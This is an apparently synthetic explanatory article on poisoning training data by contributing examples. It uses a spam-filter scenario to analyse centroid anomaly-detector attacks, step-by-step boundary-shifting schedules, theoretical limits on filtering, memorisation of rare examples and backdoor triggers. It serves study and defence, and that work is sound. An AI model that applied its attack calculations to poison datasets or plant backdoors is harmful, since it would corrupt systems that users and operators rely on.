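# Poisoning training data by contributing to it, and why malicious examples are hard to tell from rare genuine ones

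## What it means to poison a dataset by contributing to it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training examples. The attacker arranges for some of them to be misleading, and the trained model makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. An attacker can do this by breaking into the computer that holds the dataset, but often doesn't need to. Many systems learn from web pages, files that strangers upload, or reports that users send in, so anyone who can put up a web page or press a "report" button can add to the training data. In poisoning by contribution, the attacker adds examples without altering or deleting the ones already there.

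As a running example, suppose an email provider lets its users report unwanted messages. Every night, the provider adds the day's mail to its training data, labels the reported messages as spam and the rest as legitimate, and retrains its spam filter on all the data. Nobody at the provider reads the messages first. A spammer can't access the training data directly, but can send mail to the provider's customers and open a few hundred accounts to report messages.

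### How the spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Its developers don't write down the rules for sorting. They give a training algorithm a set of messages with labels, and the algorithm looks for the rule that makes the smallest total error on them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the task as finding the function f that minimises

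Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a message, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is zero when f gives the right label and normally grows as the answer gets worse. The sum has one term for every example in the training set, and nothing in the formula distinguishes a spammer's message from a legitimate sender's.

The procedure usually assumes stationarity, meaning that future messages will come from the same distribution as the stored ones. Attackers who control part of the data can easily violate this assumption. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call dealing with such violations "the crux of the secure learning problem".

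Their worked example is SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that classifies messages by the words they contain. For each word in its training mail, SpamBayes computes a score that resembles the probability that a message containing the word is spam. It then combines the scores of all the words in a new message, as if the words occurred independently, and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

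An invented example, which leaves out the smoothing that SpamBayes applies, shows how a contributor can change such a score. Suppose the word "allotment" occurs in 20 stored messages, one of them spam, for a score of 5%. A spammer then gets 20 more messages containing the word stored as spam. Now 21 of 40 are spam and the score is above 50%, although every genuine message is still in place. If the word "meeting" already occurred in 20,000 messages, 1,000 of them spam, adding 20 spam messages that contain it would only raise its score from 5% to 5.1%. How much an attacker can achieve by adding data therefore depends a good deal on how much genuine data there is about the target, and for rare targets there is little.

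### Anomalies, and why nobody reads the data first

An obvious precaution is to use a program called an anomaly detector to look for strange messages before training on them. It needs no examples of attacks. In the version that Barreno and colleagues describe, the detector finds the smallest region that contains a fixed percentage of the data observed so far, then treats anything inside the region as normal and anything outside it as anomalous. Engineers like this method when bad examples are scarce or new kinds may appear.

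If the developer sets the fixed percentage at 99%, one in a hundred of the examples used to define "normal" lies outside the region, and those examples may all be genuine. The detector measures how far an example lies from the others, without using any information about who sent it or why. An anomaly might therefore be a spammer's probe or the newsletter of a small Welsh-language gardening society. Most large collections have a long tail of genuine examples, made up of many kinds that each appear only a few times.

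From here on, "filter" on its own means any automatic step that removes examples from a dataset before training, as distinct from a spam filter. A false positive is a genuine example that a filter wrongly flags as malicious. The gardening newsletter could easily become a false positive. Some filters compare new data with a trusted reference set, a small collection of examples known to be genuine. This helps only to the extent that the reference set covers the long tail.

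An uncurated dataset is one whose entries the collector has gathered largely without a person checking each one. The main reason people don't check every entry is the size of the datasets. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, gives LAION-400M and COYO-700M as examples of web-scale datasets, and their names give their approximate number of entries in millions. A person who spent one second on each of 400 million entries, without sleeping, would need more than twelve years. Large language models pose the same problem, at least in pretraining, their first training on a very large text collection. Fine-tuning, the later training, uses smaller, chosen data that is easier for people to check.

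Manual review can also be too slow. The email provider retrains every night because spam changes, and a week of review would lose much of the benefit. Other collectors can hardly turn away criminals, because they want material that criminals produce. Security firms, for example, train their detectors on malicious software gathered from web repositories and honeypots (decoy computers that invite attack), as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

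### An attacker who can only add

The practical reason for studying this kind of attack, according to Biggio and colleagues, is that an attacker usually has no direct access to an existing training database but may be able to provide new data for it. Such an attacker can add examples but cannot edit or delete what others have supplied, or choose what the collector keeps. If the email provider discards half of all reports at random, or ignores reports from accounts less than a month old, the spammer cannot change that.

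The main measure of such an attacker's strength is the poisoned share, the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied. An attacker who adds 100 messages to 9,900 genuine ones has a poisoned share of 1%. The attacker's strength also depends on control over labels. A spammer writes the messages, but the recipients label them by deciding whether to report them. If the spammer has accounts at the provider, they can also influence the labels. Researchers call an attack "clean-label" when the attacker has no control over the labels.

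Barreno and colleagues thought the main obstacle to an attack meant to block legitimate mail was getting the messages into the training set. They thought attackers could overcome it, since many systems train on every message available. They also assumed the attacker knew the training algorithm, and often something about the training data, because they considered it safer to overestimate an opponent.

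Much of the research literature allows the attacker more than this. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) includes an attacker who knows everything about the training process and may replace up to n genuine examples with arbitrary ones. Each swap removes a genuine example as well as adding a bad one, which a spammer who can only report messages cannot do. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a more restricted attacker, who can only change labels. An attack that works only because the attacker may rewrite the dataset is weak evidence about attackers who may only add to it, so the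 attacker's permissions need checking for each result.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own engineers, describes two hypothetical attacks that help define poisoning by contribution. In the first, an attacker poisons a malware collection by submitting antivirus software to it, so that a detector learns to treat the antivirus program as malicious. In the second, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website, until somebody breaks into the website and changes the figures. This also harms the model, but it isn't poisoning by contribution because the attacker had to break in to change the data.

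### What the attacker may be after

Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour on chosen inputs only. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so they look alike to a spam filter that ignores word order. Once the filter has learned to accept the harmless message, it may well accept the pitch. Barreno and colleagues note that the scheme works only if the provider retrains the filter before the real campaign begins, and that words strongly typical of spam would be harder to make look harmless.

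Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse in general. The spammer might fill reported messages with ordinary vocabulary, so that the spam filter learns to associate everyday words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Users who lose enough mail will turn the filter off, and then they will see the advertisements. Some attacks fall between targeted and indiscriminate, such as one meant to ruin only a single company's mail. A provider that tracks overall accuracy may notice indiscriminate poisoning, but targeted attacks cause no significant loss of overall performance, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes them as harder to detect.

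A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For instance, the spammer might teach the spam filter to pass any message with a certain odd string of characters in its footer. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker has to insert the trigger twice, first in the training data and then in the message that exploits the backdoor.

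All of these differ from fooling a finished model with a single input, which researchers call evasion. A spammer who swaps familiar spam words for unusual synonyms may get one message through, but the spam filter does not change. *SAGE* distinguishes poisoning from evasion because poisoning happens during training, so its effects can last. By this distinction, planting a misleading page for a system that fetches web pages when somebody asks a question, known as retrieval, is evasion, because the page can change the answer without changing the model.

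If a spam filter keeps retraining on the mail it receives, a message that evades the filter can also poison its training data. For example, when a spammer's disguised message gets through and nobody reports it, the system stores it as an example of legitimate mail.

### Earlier history

Researchers studied poisoning well before anyone trained on web-scale data. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that a learner can in general keep its error rate to ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training examples, which is just under 4.8% for an error rate of 5%. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley classified attacks by influence ("causative" attacks alter training, while "exploratory" ones only probe the result), by specificity (from targeted to indiscriminate), and by the damage they do (an integrity attack gets hostile input accepted, while an availability attack causes so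 many errors that the system becomes useless). Poisoning by contribution is a causative attack by someone who is only permitted to add data. The group also remarked, without testing it, that gradual causative attacks on a system that keeps learning may be hard to detect. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks came from computer security, against a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam classifier in 2008.

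### Microsoft's three claims

In February 2019 Microsoft published a short statement, *Securing the future of AI and machine learning at Microsoft*, with a list of "early findings" from a longer paper. One item on the list joins three claims:

1. Machine-learning models are largely unable to tell malicious input from harmless anomalies.
2. Attackers don't need to compromise a dataset that they are free to contribute to, and such poisoning can go unnoticed while the model inexplicably gets worse.
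3. Over time, "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data", provided that its format is correct and there is enough of it.

The statement gives no experiment, figure or case to support its claims. On the download page for the longer paper, Microsoft (2024) describes the contents as "early thinking" along with lessons from building its own products. The claims therefore have some value as the testimony of experienced engineers, but they still need to be tested, and tested separately, because a dataset might be wide open to strangers and still have a filter that catches nearly everything they do.

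The claim about anomalies depends heavily on what information the model has. From the text alone, a spammer's odd message and the gardening society's newsletter may be hard to separate. Provenance, the record of where an example came from, who supplied it and when, may make telling them apart much easier. For example, two hundred reports from accounts opened on the same afternoon look suspicious whatever the messages contain. In the same statement, Microsoft recommended provenance tools for finding out which data had influenced a decision and whether that data was trustworthy.

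Anyone is "free to contribute" in the sense that anyone may send the email provider a message, but whether the message is kept until training depends on the provider. One would expect indiscriminate poisoning to make a model worse for no apparent reason, whereas targeted poisoning might cause no noticeable decline.

The claim about trust is the vaguest of the three. "Confidence" could mean the model's estimate that an input belongs to a class, or how much the collector trusts a source. Microsoft put no number on "sufficiently high" and didn't make clear whether it would be a count of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. The difference matters a lot for a provider whose dataset grows every night, because a fixed count becomes a smaller and smaller share.

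The company's guidance was blunter by November 2019, when Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time. They reasoned that standard ways to detect and mitigate it were lacking and that so many systems depended on uncurated public datasets. They told engineers to assume that their training data was already poisoned, and to ask who could contribute to it and how they would know if something was wrong. They rated targeted poisoning "critical" and indiscriminate poisoning "important", one step lower.

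Their advice is somewhat at odds with the February claims, though. They say engineers should learn to distinguish anomalous entries from malicious ones, which models supposedly can't do. They also recommend checking daily for shifts in the data, because poisoning "injects outlying training samples". An anomaly detector would flag poisoned examples if they always lay far from the rest, but it would also flag the gardeners. It won't flag poisoned examples if an attacker can make them look ordinary or wait until they become ordinary.

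A theorem about poisoning can establish what follows from its assumptions, whether or not any real system meets them. An experiment can establish that an attack or defence worked on the models and data the researchers tried. Measurements of the web can establish how much of a real dataset outsiders could have written, but not that anyone used the opportunity to poison it. A case report can establish that somebody tried, but rarely how many others have tried without being noticed.

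## Mathematical results: how accepted inputs shift the boundary of what is normal

Some anomaly detectors keep learning from the data they accept. An attacker can exploit this by sending a series of examples that are each only slightly unusual, until the detector accepts something it would have rejected at the start. For one very simple detector, researchers have proved how far an attacker can shift the boundary of what it accepts this way and how many examples that takes.

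The work grew out of an email-virus detector that Nelson built with colleagues at Berkeley and describes in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). The detector turned each outgoing message into seven numbers, such as the number of attached files and the rate at which mail was going out, and looked for messages unlike the normal ones. The team had never considered that an attacker might contaminate the training data. Nelson then studied that possibility for a simpler detector that was easier to analyse, in a 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper with Anthony Joseph. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, a textbook chapter by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), credits these two works with the first analysis of the problem.

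### A detector that averages what it accepts

The detector represents every example as a point in space, with one coordinate for each measurement. It starts with n genuine points, computes their average c, and accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

The detector accepts a point x only if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centre. It adds accepted points to the data and recomputes the average, and it discards rejected points. Kloft and Laskov (2012) defend the fixed radius as realistic in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and a detector that adjusted its own radius would give attackers something else to poison. The method is crude but fast, and engineers have used it to detect network intrusions and to monitor the vibration of jet engines.

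Suppose the email provider runs such a detector, and a spammer wants it to accept a message, called the target, that lies well outside the boundary. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker can "append" to the training data but not "write" to it, so the attacker can poison the data only by contributing to it.

The spammer's best choice is a message exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the target. If the spammer sent the target itself straight away, the detector would reject it and learn nothing from it. An accepted message moves the average towards itself, and it moves the average more the further it lies from the centre. Once the detector accepts the message on the boundary, the average and the boundary both shift slightly towards the target, so the spammer can place the next message slightly further out.

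Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the target, in units of r. If the target starts 3r from the centre, the detector will accept it once the centre is within r of it, so D must reach 2. Suppose also that the detector started with n = 1,000 genuine messages.

### Keeping all the data

If the detector never deletes anything, the first attack message is one of n + 1 points and moves the average by r/(n + 1). The next one moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on, so each message has a little less effect than the one before. After i attack messages,

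D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Nelson and Joseph found in 2006 that the attacker's effort has to grow exponentially with D, and Kloft and Laskov proved it again using this sum. Solving the inequality for i gives i ≥ n(e^D − 1), or about 6,389 messages in the example. Each additional radius multiplies the total stored data by e, about 2.7. For a target that required D = 5, the spammer would need more than 147,000 messages.

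These figures assume that the detector recomputes its average after every message. The email provider retrains only once a night, which costs the spammer more, because all the messages sent on one day have to fit inside the same boundary. Nelson worked out the best schedule by treating it as a puzzle about stacking blocks so that they stick out as far as possible over a cliff edge. With T rounds of retraining, the spammer needs at least

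n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

messages. That comes to about 8,300 over ten nights and 26,000 over three. Two nights are not enough for any number of messages, because the centre always moves by less than one radius in a single round. The ten-night schedule enlarges the dataset by a quarter each night, so the spammer starts with 250 messages and sends about 1,860 on the last day.

### Forgetting old data

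Nelson pointed out that a detector that keeps all its data adapts less to ordinary change as the data accumulates. Suppose the true average of the provider's genuine mail moves by half a radius and stays there. A detector holding a million old messages needs a million new ones before its centre has covered half of the gap. Kloft and Laskov write that this "essentially defeats the main purpose" of a detector that learns as it goes.

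They therefore studied detectors with a fixed window, which always hold the weight of n points. In the version they call "average-out", the detector makes room for each new point by removing one point's worth of the current average. An attack message on the boundary now moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it. If all the new messages come from the attacker,

D = i/n

In the example the spammer needs 2,000 messages instead of 6,389. For D = 5 the number is 5,000 instead of 147,000.

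The fixed window does let the detector adapt. With n = 1,000, about 700 genuine messages close half of the gap after a change. But the detector gives each new message the same weight, 1/n, whether it comes from a genuine sender or the spammer, so a window that helps it follow real change also lets the spammer shift it with few messages. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise, which slows both adaptation and the attack.

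Choosing the deleted points differently doesn't help much. Deleting a random old point gives the same D on average, and deleting the oldest point is no safer. Kloft and Laskov also tested deleting the stored point most similar to the new one, which they had some hope for because it should preserve variety. They simulated 500 attack points against a window of 100, using artificial data with between 2 and 100 dimensions. D still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and faster in higher dimensions. With enough dimensions, this rule was less secure than average-out.

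For nearby targets, though, forgetting makes little difference. Reaching D = 0.1 takes about 105 messages if the detector keeps everything and 100 if it has a fixed window. Real targets may well be that close. The exploits that Kloft and Laskov later tried on real web traffic all lay less than a fifth of a radius beyond the boundary.

### Genuine data pulls the centre back

An attacker who supplies every new message is an extreme case, because the provider's other customers keep receiving mail during an attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered an average-out detector where each new point comes from the attacker with probability v (the poisoned share) and otherwise from a genuine source.

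Each attack message pushes the centre outwards by r/n. Genuine messages still cluster around the original centre, so each of them pulls the centre back by an average of D × r/n. The expected change in D from one new message is therefore

[v − (1 − v)D]/n

At first D is zero and nothing resists the push. The pull grows as the centre moves away, until it balances the push at

D = v/(1 − v)

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved that the expected value of D never exceeds this limit. They wrote that the attack then fails "even with an arbitrarily large effort".

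If the spammer in the example sends 10% of the new messages, the centre moves only to about D = 0.11. It covers 95% of that distance after about 3,300 new messages, about 330 of them the spammer's, and sending more at the same rate then barely moves it. To reach D = 2, the spammer would have to send more than two thirds of the new messages. With a 70% share, this would take about 6,500 new messages, about 4,500 of them the spammer's.

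The table shows how the requirements grow with distance, for a detector that starts with 1,000 genuine messages.

| Distance D the centre must move | Attack messages if the detector keeps everything | Attack messages with a fixed window and no new genuine data | Share needed with a fixed window if genuine data keeps arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | more than 9% |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | more than 33% |
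| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | more than 50% |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | more than 67% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | more than 83% |

The limit applies to the average outcome, so the centre could by chance move somewhat beyond it. These fluctuations become small when the window is large. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with a 5% share and a window of 100,000, the centre closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 new points.

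### When the detector starts rejecting genuine data

The proof of the limit assumes that the detector accepts every genuine point, however far the centre has moved. Kloft and Laskov call this assumption "somewhat unrealistic". By the end of the attack in the example, the centre would be 2r from where it started, and a real detector would be rejecting practically all genuine mail, which could then no longer pull the centre back.

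This favours the defender considerably. A genuine message that a real detector accepts lies within r of the centre, so it pulls the centre back by at most r/n. One attack message pushes the centre outwards by the same amount. A spammer who sends more than half of the new mail will therefore succeed eventually, however distant the target, so the 67% and 83% in the table overstate the defender's safety.

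Malicious messages can keep moving the centre even when they are a minority. Suppose that messages differ in only one measurement, and that genuine ones are spread evenly from r below the original centre to r above it. Their pull back towards the original centre is then strongest at D = 1, where the detector still accepts half of them. Any malicious share above 20% overcomes this pull, and the centre keeps moving away. With a 10% share, the centre still stops, but at about D = 0.25 instead of 0.11.

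Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to limit the false positive rate. If the detector starts rejecting more than a fraction α of genuine points, it returns to an earlier, safe state. The expected D then stays below

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

For a 10% share and α = 1%, this is about 0.12, only slightly above the original limit. The proof also assumes that genuine data is symmetric along the direction of the attack, so that the resets don't themselves help the attacker.

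The false positive rate is hard to measure because the provider has to know which of the rejected messages were genuine, and the detector can't provide that information. A trusted reference set could be used to estimate the rate if it resembled current mail. Kloft and Laskov propose holding new data back for perhaps a day, until there is enough to estimate the rate, before training on it. They don't explain how the operator would determine which of that data is genuine.

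### A known detector, one cluster and data that stays put

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state exactly. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. They add that an attacker who can watch the same traffic will see roughly the same data. The limit v/(1 − v) still holds if the attacker knows less, because such an attacker could not do better. The assumption matters more for the claim that attacks on a forgetful detector take little effort.

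Two studies give some evidence of how much an attacker loses by knowing less. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) proves that an attacker can do nearly as well as possible without full knowledge of where the data comes from, although this attacker can alter examples on their way to the learner. Lack of knowledge mattered more in a face-recognition study, *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019). Some phones add new pictures of their owner to the stored template after a successful unlock, to keep up with changes such as a new beard or different lighting. The study's attack used a series of altered faces leading from the owner's towards the attacker's, each similar enough for the system to accept. Attackers who knew the recognition network, but not the owner's stored template, succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. The success rate was about 15%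 for attackers who didn't know the network.

The same study found a weakness in this kind of attack that the theorems don't cover. An attacker does best by moving the centre in a straight line, but genuine variation seldom goes so steadily in one direction. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that looked for this pattern, and it caught over 99% of attacks after two injected samples. However, it also raised false alarms on genuine samples. At the setting where missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, both error rates were between 7% and 14%, depending on the kind of genuine variation.

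Another assumption is that genuine data doesn't change over time. If genuine mail happens to move towards the spammer's target, the centre moves with it, without any effort from the spammer. Watching for movement may not help the provider much, because customers' habits change too. *Online AutoML* (2026) compared the alarms of a standard drift detector, a program that signals when data seems to have changed, with the positions of poisoned examples in a stream of data from connected devices. When the attacker flipped labels, no alarm coincided with a poisoned example. When the attacker added noise, one of 24 alarms did in one of the test settings. This comparison could miss alarms that came a little after the poisoning that caused them, but it gives little reason to treat drift alarms as poisoning alarms. Drift detectors can also be attacked, and Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical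 Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently on them.

Finally, the detector draws one ball around one cluster. Kloft and Laskov extend their proofs to kernels, mathematical mappings that let a ball in one space correspond to a complicated shape in another. With a kernel, the attacker may be unable to construct a real message that matches the ideal attack point, so the theorems can overestimate what an attacker can do.

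A single ball also tends to reject rare genuine messages. If the gardening society's newsletter lies outside the boundary, the detector will reject it every week. Rejected messages never enter the average, so repeated arrivals don't move the boundary toward the newsletter. The spammer gets in by deliberately approaching in small steps, which an honest sender would have no reason to do.

### When low-confidence data becomes trusted

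Microsoft claimed in 2019 that low-confidence malicious data becomes trusted over time if there is enough of it. For the averaging detector, "confidence" can be defined exactly as how close a point lies to the centre. An attack message arrives on the boundary, with the lowest confidence that the detector accepts. If the attacker supplies all the new data and the window holds 1,000 points, the centre reaches the position of the first attack message after 1,000 messages. That position now has the highest possible confidence, so Microsoft's claim is a theorem in this case. The claim is also a theorem if the detector keeps all its data, but the centre then needs about 1,718 messages to move the same distance, and more if the detector started with more genuine data.

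The claim is false if the attacker has a 10% share, genuine data keeps arriving around the old centre, and the detector keeps accepting that data. The first attack message then stays at least 0.89r from the centre on average, however many more the attacker sends at the same rate. This attack still threatens targets within 0.11r of the old boundary, but not more distant ones.

Under these conditions, an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the new data, not on the number of examples. This gives some theoretical support for limiting how much each contributor can add. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction for classifiers that learn from a stream of data. It defines a defence as weak if a simple attack can succeed with a small number of points, and as strong if no attack can succeed, however many points it uses.

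The provider may get little warning that an attacker's share of the data is large enough for the attack to work. The averaging detector's centre moves gradually, but the detector still classifies the target as abnormal until the boundary reaches it. *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) proves a similar result for a simple linear classifier, although the attacker there alters the labels of incoming data, which is more than a contributor can do. The stronger the attack, the closer the classifier settles to the attacker's chosen model. If that model gives the opposite of every right answer and the classifier learns from very large batches, accuracy doesn't fall until the classifier is halfway to that model, and then it collapses.

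A spammer's share of the training data depends on how the provider divides it. The spammer may send only a tiny fraction of the whole service's mail. But if the provider runs a separate detector for each customer, and the gardening society gets twenty genuine messages a day, the spammer can outnumber them by sending twenty-one.

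## Mathematical results: when malicious and rare genuine examples cannot be told apart

The averaging detector is crude, but some limits on separating the spammer's messages from unusual genuine ones apply to every filter.

### What a filter has to go on

A filter decides whether to keep a message based on the message itself and perhaps the rest of the dataset. The sender's intention isn't part of the input. If a spammer sends a message identical to one from the gardening society, the filter has to treat them alike, so it either keeps the spammer's message or discards the society's.

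Usually the messages are only similar. Let P be the probability distribution of rare genuine messages and Q the distribution of malicious ones. A filter flags some set S of possible messages. Its false positive rate on rare genuine messages is P(S), the probability that one of them falls in S, and it misses a fraction 1 − Q(S) of the malicious ones. The two error rates add up to

1 − [Q(S) − P(S)]

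The best filter uses the set S that maximizes the bracket. This maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines TV equivalently as half the sum, over all possible messages, of the absolute difference between each message's probabilities under P and Q. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no message could come from both.

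Any filter's two error rates therefore sum to at least 1 − TV. If TV is 0, a filter that catches 70% of malicious messages also flags 70% of the rare genuine ones, which is no better than flagging messages at random. *Distributed Channel Synthesis* (2012), a paper on information theory, uses the same reasoning to conclude that reliable detection is impossible when TV is small.

For example, suppose a filter checks only whether a message has only a link, only an attachment, or both. The proportions are 50%, 30% and 20% among rare genuine messages, and 40%, 30% and 30% among malicious ones, so TV is 0.1. The filter can minimize the sum of its two error rates by flagging messages that have both. It then misses 70% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 20% of the genuine ones, for a sum of 90%.

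The limit depends on the information the filter receives. Suppose the provider adds the age of the sender's account, and 80% of malicious messages come from accounts less than a week old, compared with 5% of the rare genuine ones. Flagging new accounts then lowers the sum of the error rates to 25%, at least until the spammer starts using older accounts.

The most doubtful premise is that an attacker can imitate genuine data and still do harm. If the spammer's contributions followed the distribution of all genuine mail, labels included, they would just be more training data. An attack therefore has to differ from genuine data in some way. The attacker can attach wrong labels, or can imitate one rare kind of message and make it more common. With the second method, none of the messages may look wrong individually, even though the dataset as a whole has changed.

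### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

Instead of filtering, the provider could look for a learning algorithm that works well despite some malicious examples. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* shows that any such algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε only if the share of malicious examples is below ε/(1 + ε). The proof constructs two situations that call for opposite answers but produce the same training data.

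Their proof can be illustrated with email. Suppose 95% of legitimate mail is ordinary and the other 5% is either all allotment newsletters or all seed catalogues. Whichever of the two isn't legitimate is spam. If newsletters are legitimate, a sample of 2,000 legitimate messages contains 1,900 ordinary ones and 100 newsletters, and a spammer adds 100 catalogues labelled "legitimate". If catalogues are legitimate, the sample contains 1,900 ordinary messages and 100 catalogues, and the spammer adds 100 newsletters with the same label. Either way, the provider ends up with 1,900 ordinary messages, 100 newsletters and 100 catalogues.

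The spammer does the same in reverse to the messages labelled as spam. Nothing in the data then shows which situation is real, so in one of the two situations, any rule the algorithm learns will misclassify at least 5% of legitimate mail or at least 5% of spam. The spammer supplied 100 of the 2,100 messages, or 4.8%.

A larger dataset doesn't help, because the proportions are the same at any size. Below the limit, learning is possible in principle, but *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples needed grows without bound as the malicious share approaches the limit. Kearns and Li also proved that an algorithm that picks a rule disagreeing with as few training examples as possible can keep its error below ε if the malicious share is under ε/4. For an error rate of 5%, the tolerable share therefore lies between 1.25% and 4.8%. Finding a rule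 with the fewest disagreements may take an impractical amount of computing time.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that covers every possible distribution of mail, but a particular provider with 5% malicious data may still do much better. The attacker also has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the algorithm.

Like someone who can only contribute, though, this attacker can't choose which genuine examples the learner goes without, because each example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this attacker with a second one, who inspects the whole dataset and then picks which examples to replace. It finds that the difference hardly matters if a practical algorithm has to work for every distribution of data, but can matter a great deal if the algorithm only has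 to work for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are tasks that an algorithm can learn well when the first attacker poisons a certain share of the data, but on which no practical algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy when the second attacker replaces a hundredth of that share. An attacker who can only add examples also leaves contradictions, such as the same message with both labels, which a learner can use as evidence.

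Kearns and Li found a much lower limit for some learners that receive examples of only one class, as an anomaly detector does. Suppose a provider has 200,000 genuine messages, including 100 from each of 100 rare kinds, and a spammer adds 100 messages of another rare kind. If the detector rejects all 101 equally common rare kinds, it loses 5% of genuine mail, but any kind it accepts could be the spammer's.

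The spammer needed only 0.05% of the data because the attack had to match the frequency of one rare kind of mail, not of all the rare kinds combined. A detector that accepted one kind at random would be wrong only once in 101 times, so the theorem applies to learners that must be more reliable than that. But that detector would reject nearly all the rare genuine mail.

### The cost of discarding anomalies

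The provider could discard every anomaly, including rare genuine messages. Vitaly Feldman's theory of the long tail explains why this may make the model less accurate.

Feldman observed that neural networks often fit even mislabelled and very unusual training examples, which seems wasteful, and defined a measure of how far a model memorises an example. As *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks* (2022) explains, the measure compares how likely the model is to give the example's label with and without that example in the training data. If a model labels the Welsh gardening newsletter correctly 90% of the time after training on it, and 20% of the time otherwise, it has largely memorised the newsletter.

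Feldman proved, in a simple theoretical model, that a learner has to memorise rare examples to come close to the best possible accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) summarises the reason. When a kind of message occurs once in the training data, the learner can't know whether it will occur again, but if there are many such kinds, together they make up a significant part of future data.

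Suppose 5,000 kinds of message each make up one in 100,000 of the provider's genuine messages, or 5% altogether. In a sample of 100,000 genuine messages, about 1,840 of these kinds will occur exactly once. Discarding the messages that occur only once would leave the spam filter with no example of those kinds, which will make up 1.8% of future genuine mail. Misclassifying even half of that mail would nearly double the error rate of a spam filter that is wrong 1% of the time.

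Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by estimating how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image. They found that memorisation significantly improved accuracy on several standard benchmarks. According to *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), nobody had yet tested the theory systematically on text.

Memorisation is another reason why rare targets are easy to poison. A model that can learn what to do with a Welsh newsletter from one example can also learn the wrong thing from one malicious example. A developer could make the model ignore isolated examples, but it would then lose some accuracy on rare genuine inputs.

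### Few malicious examples among many genuine ones

Even a filter with low error rates can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose a dataset of one million examples contains 250 malicious ones, and a filter flags 99% of malicious examples and 1% of genuine ones. It flags about 248 malicious examples and 9,998 genuine ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged examples are malicious. Someone checking the flagged examples by hand would read about 41 for each malicious one.

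The provider could skip the checking and delete everything flagged. This would remove nearly all the poison, along with 1% of the genuine data. But most of an anomaly detector's false positives come from the long tail. If the tail makes up 5% of the genuine data and contains all the false positives, the provider loses a fifth of the tail.

For half of the flagged examples to be malicious, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.025%, or one genuine example in 4,000. Real filters can have much higher rates, even on unpoisoned data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) reports five runs of a filter on an unpoisoned image collection, differing only in the random seed for training. The filter flagged 3.0% of the images in one run, 3.5% in another, and none in the other three. The same filter produced no false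 positives on a collection of chest X-rays.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observed that almost all tests of backdoor defences use only backdoored models and don't report how often the defence wrongly flags a clean one.

### Backdoors that look natural, and some that are

An attacker has to plant a trigger in the training data to create a backdoor, but this doesn't necessarily make the backdoor easier to find than ordinary poison. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that it can't be distinguished from genuine features without assumptions about the data or the attack.

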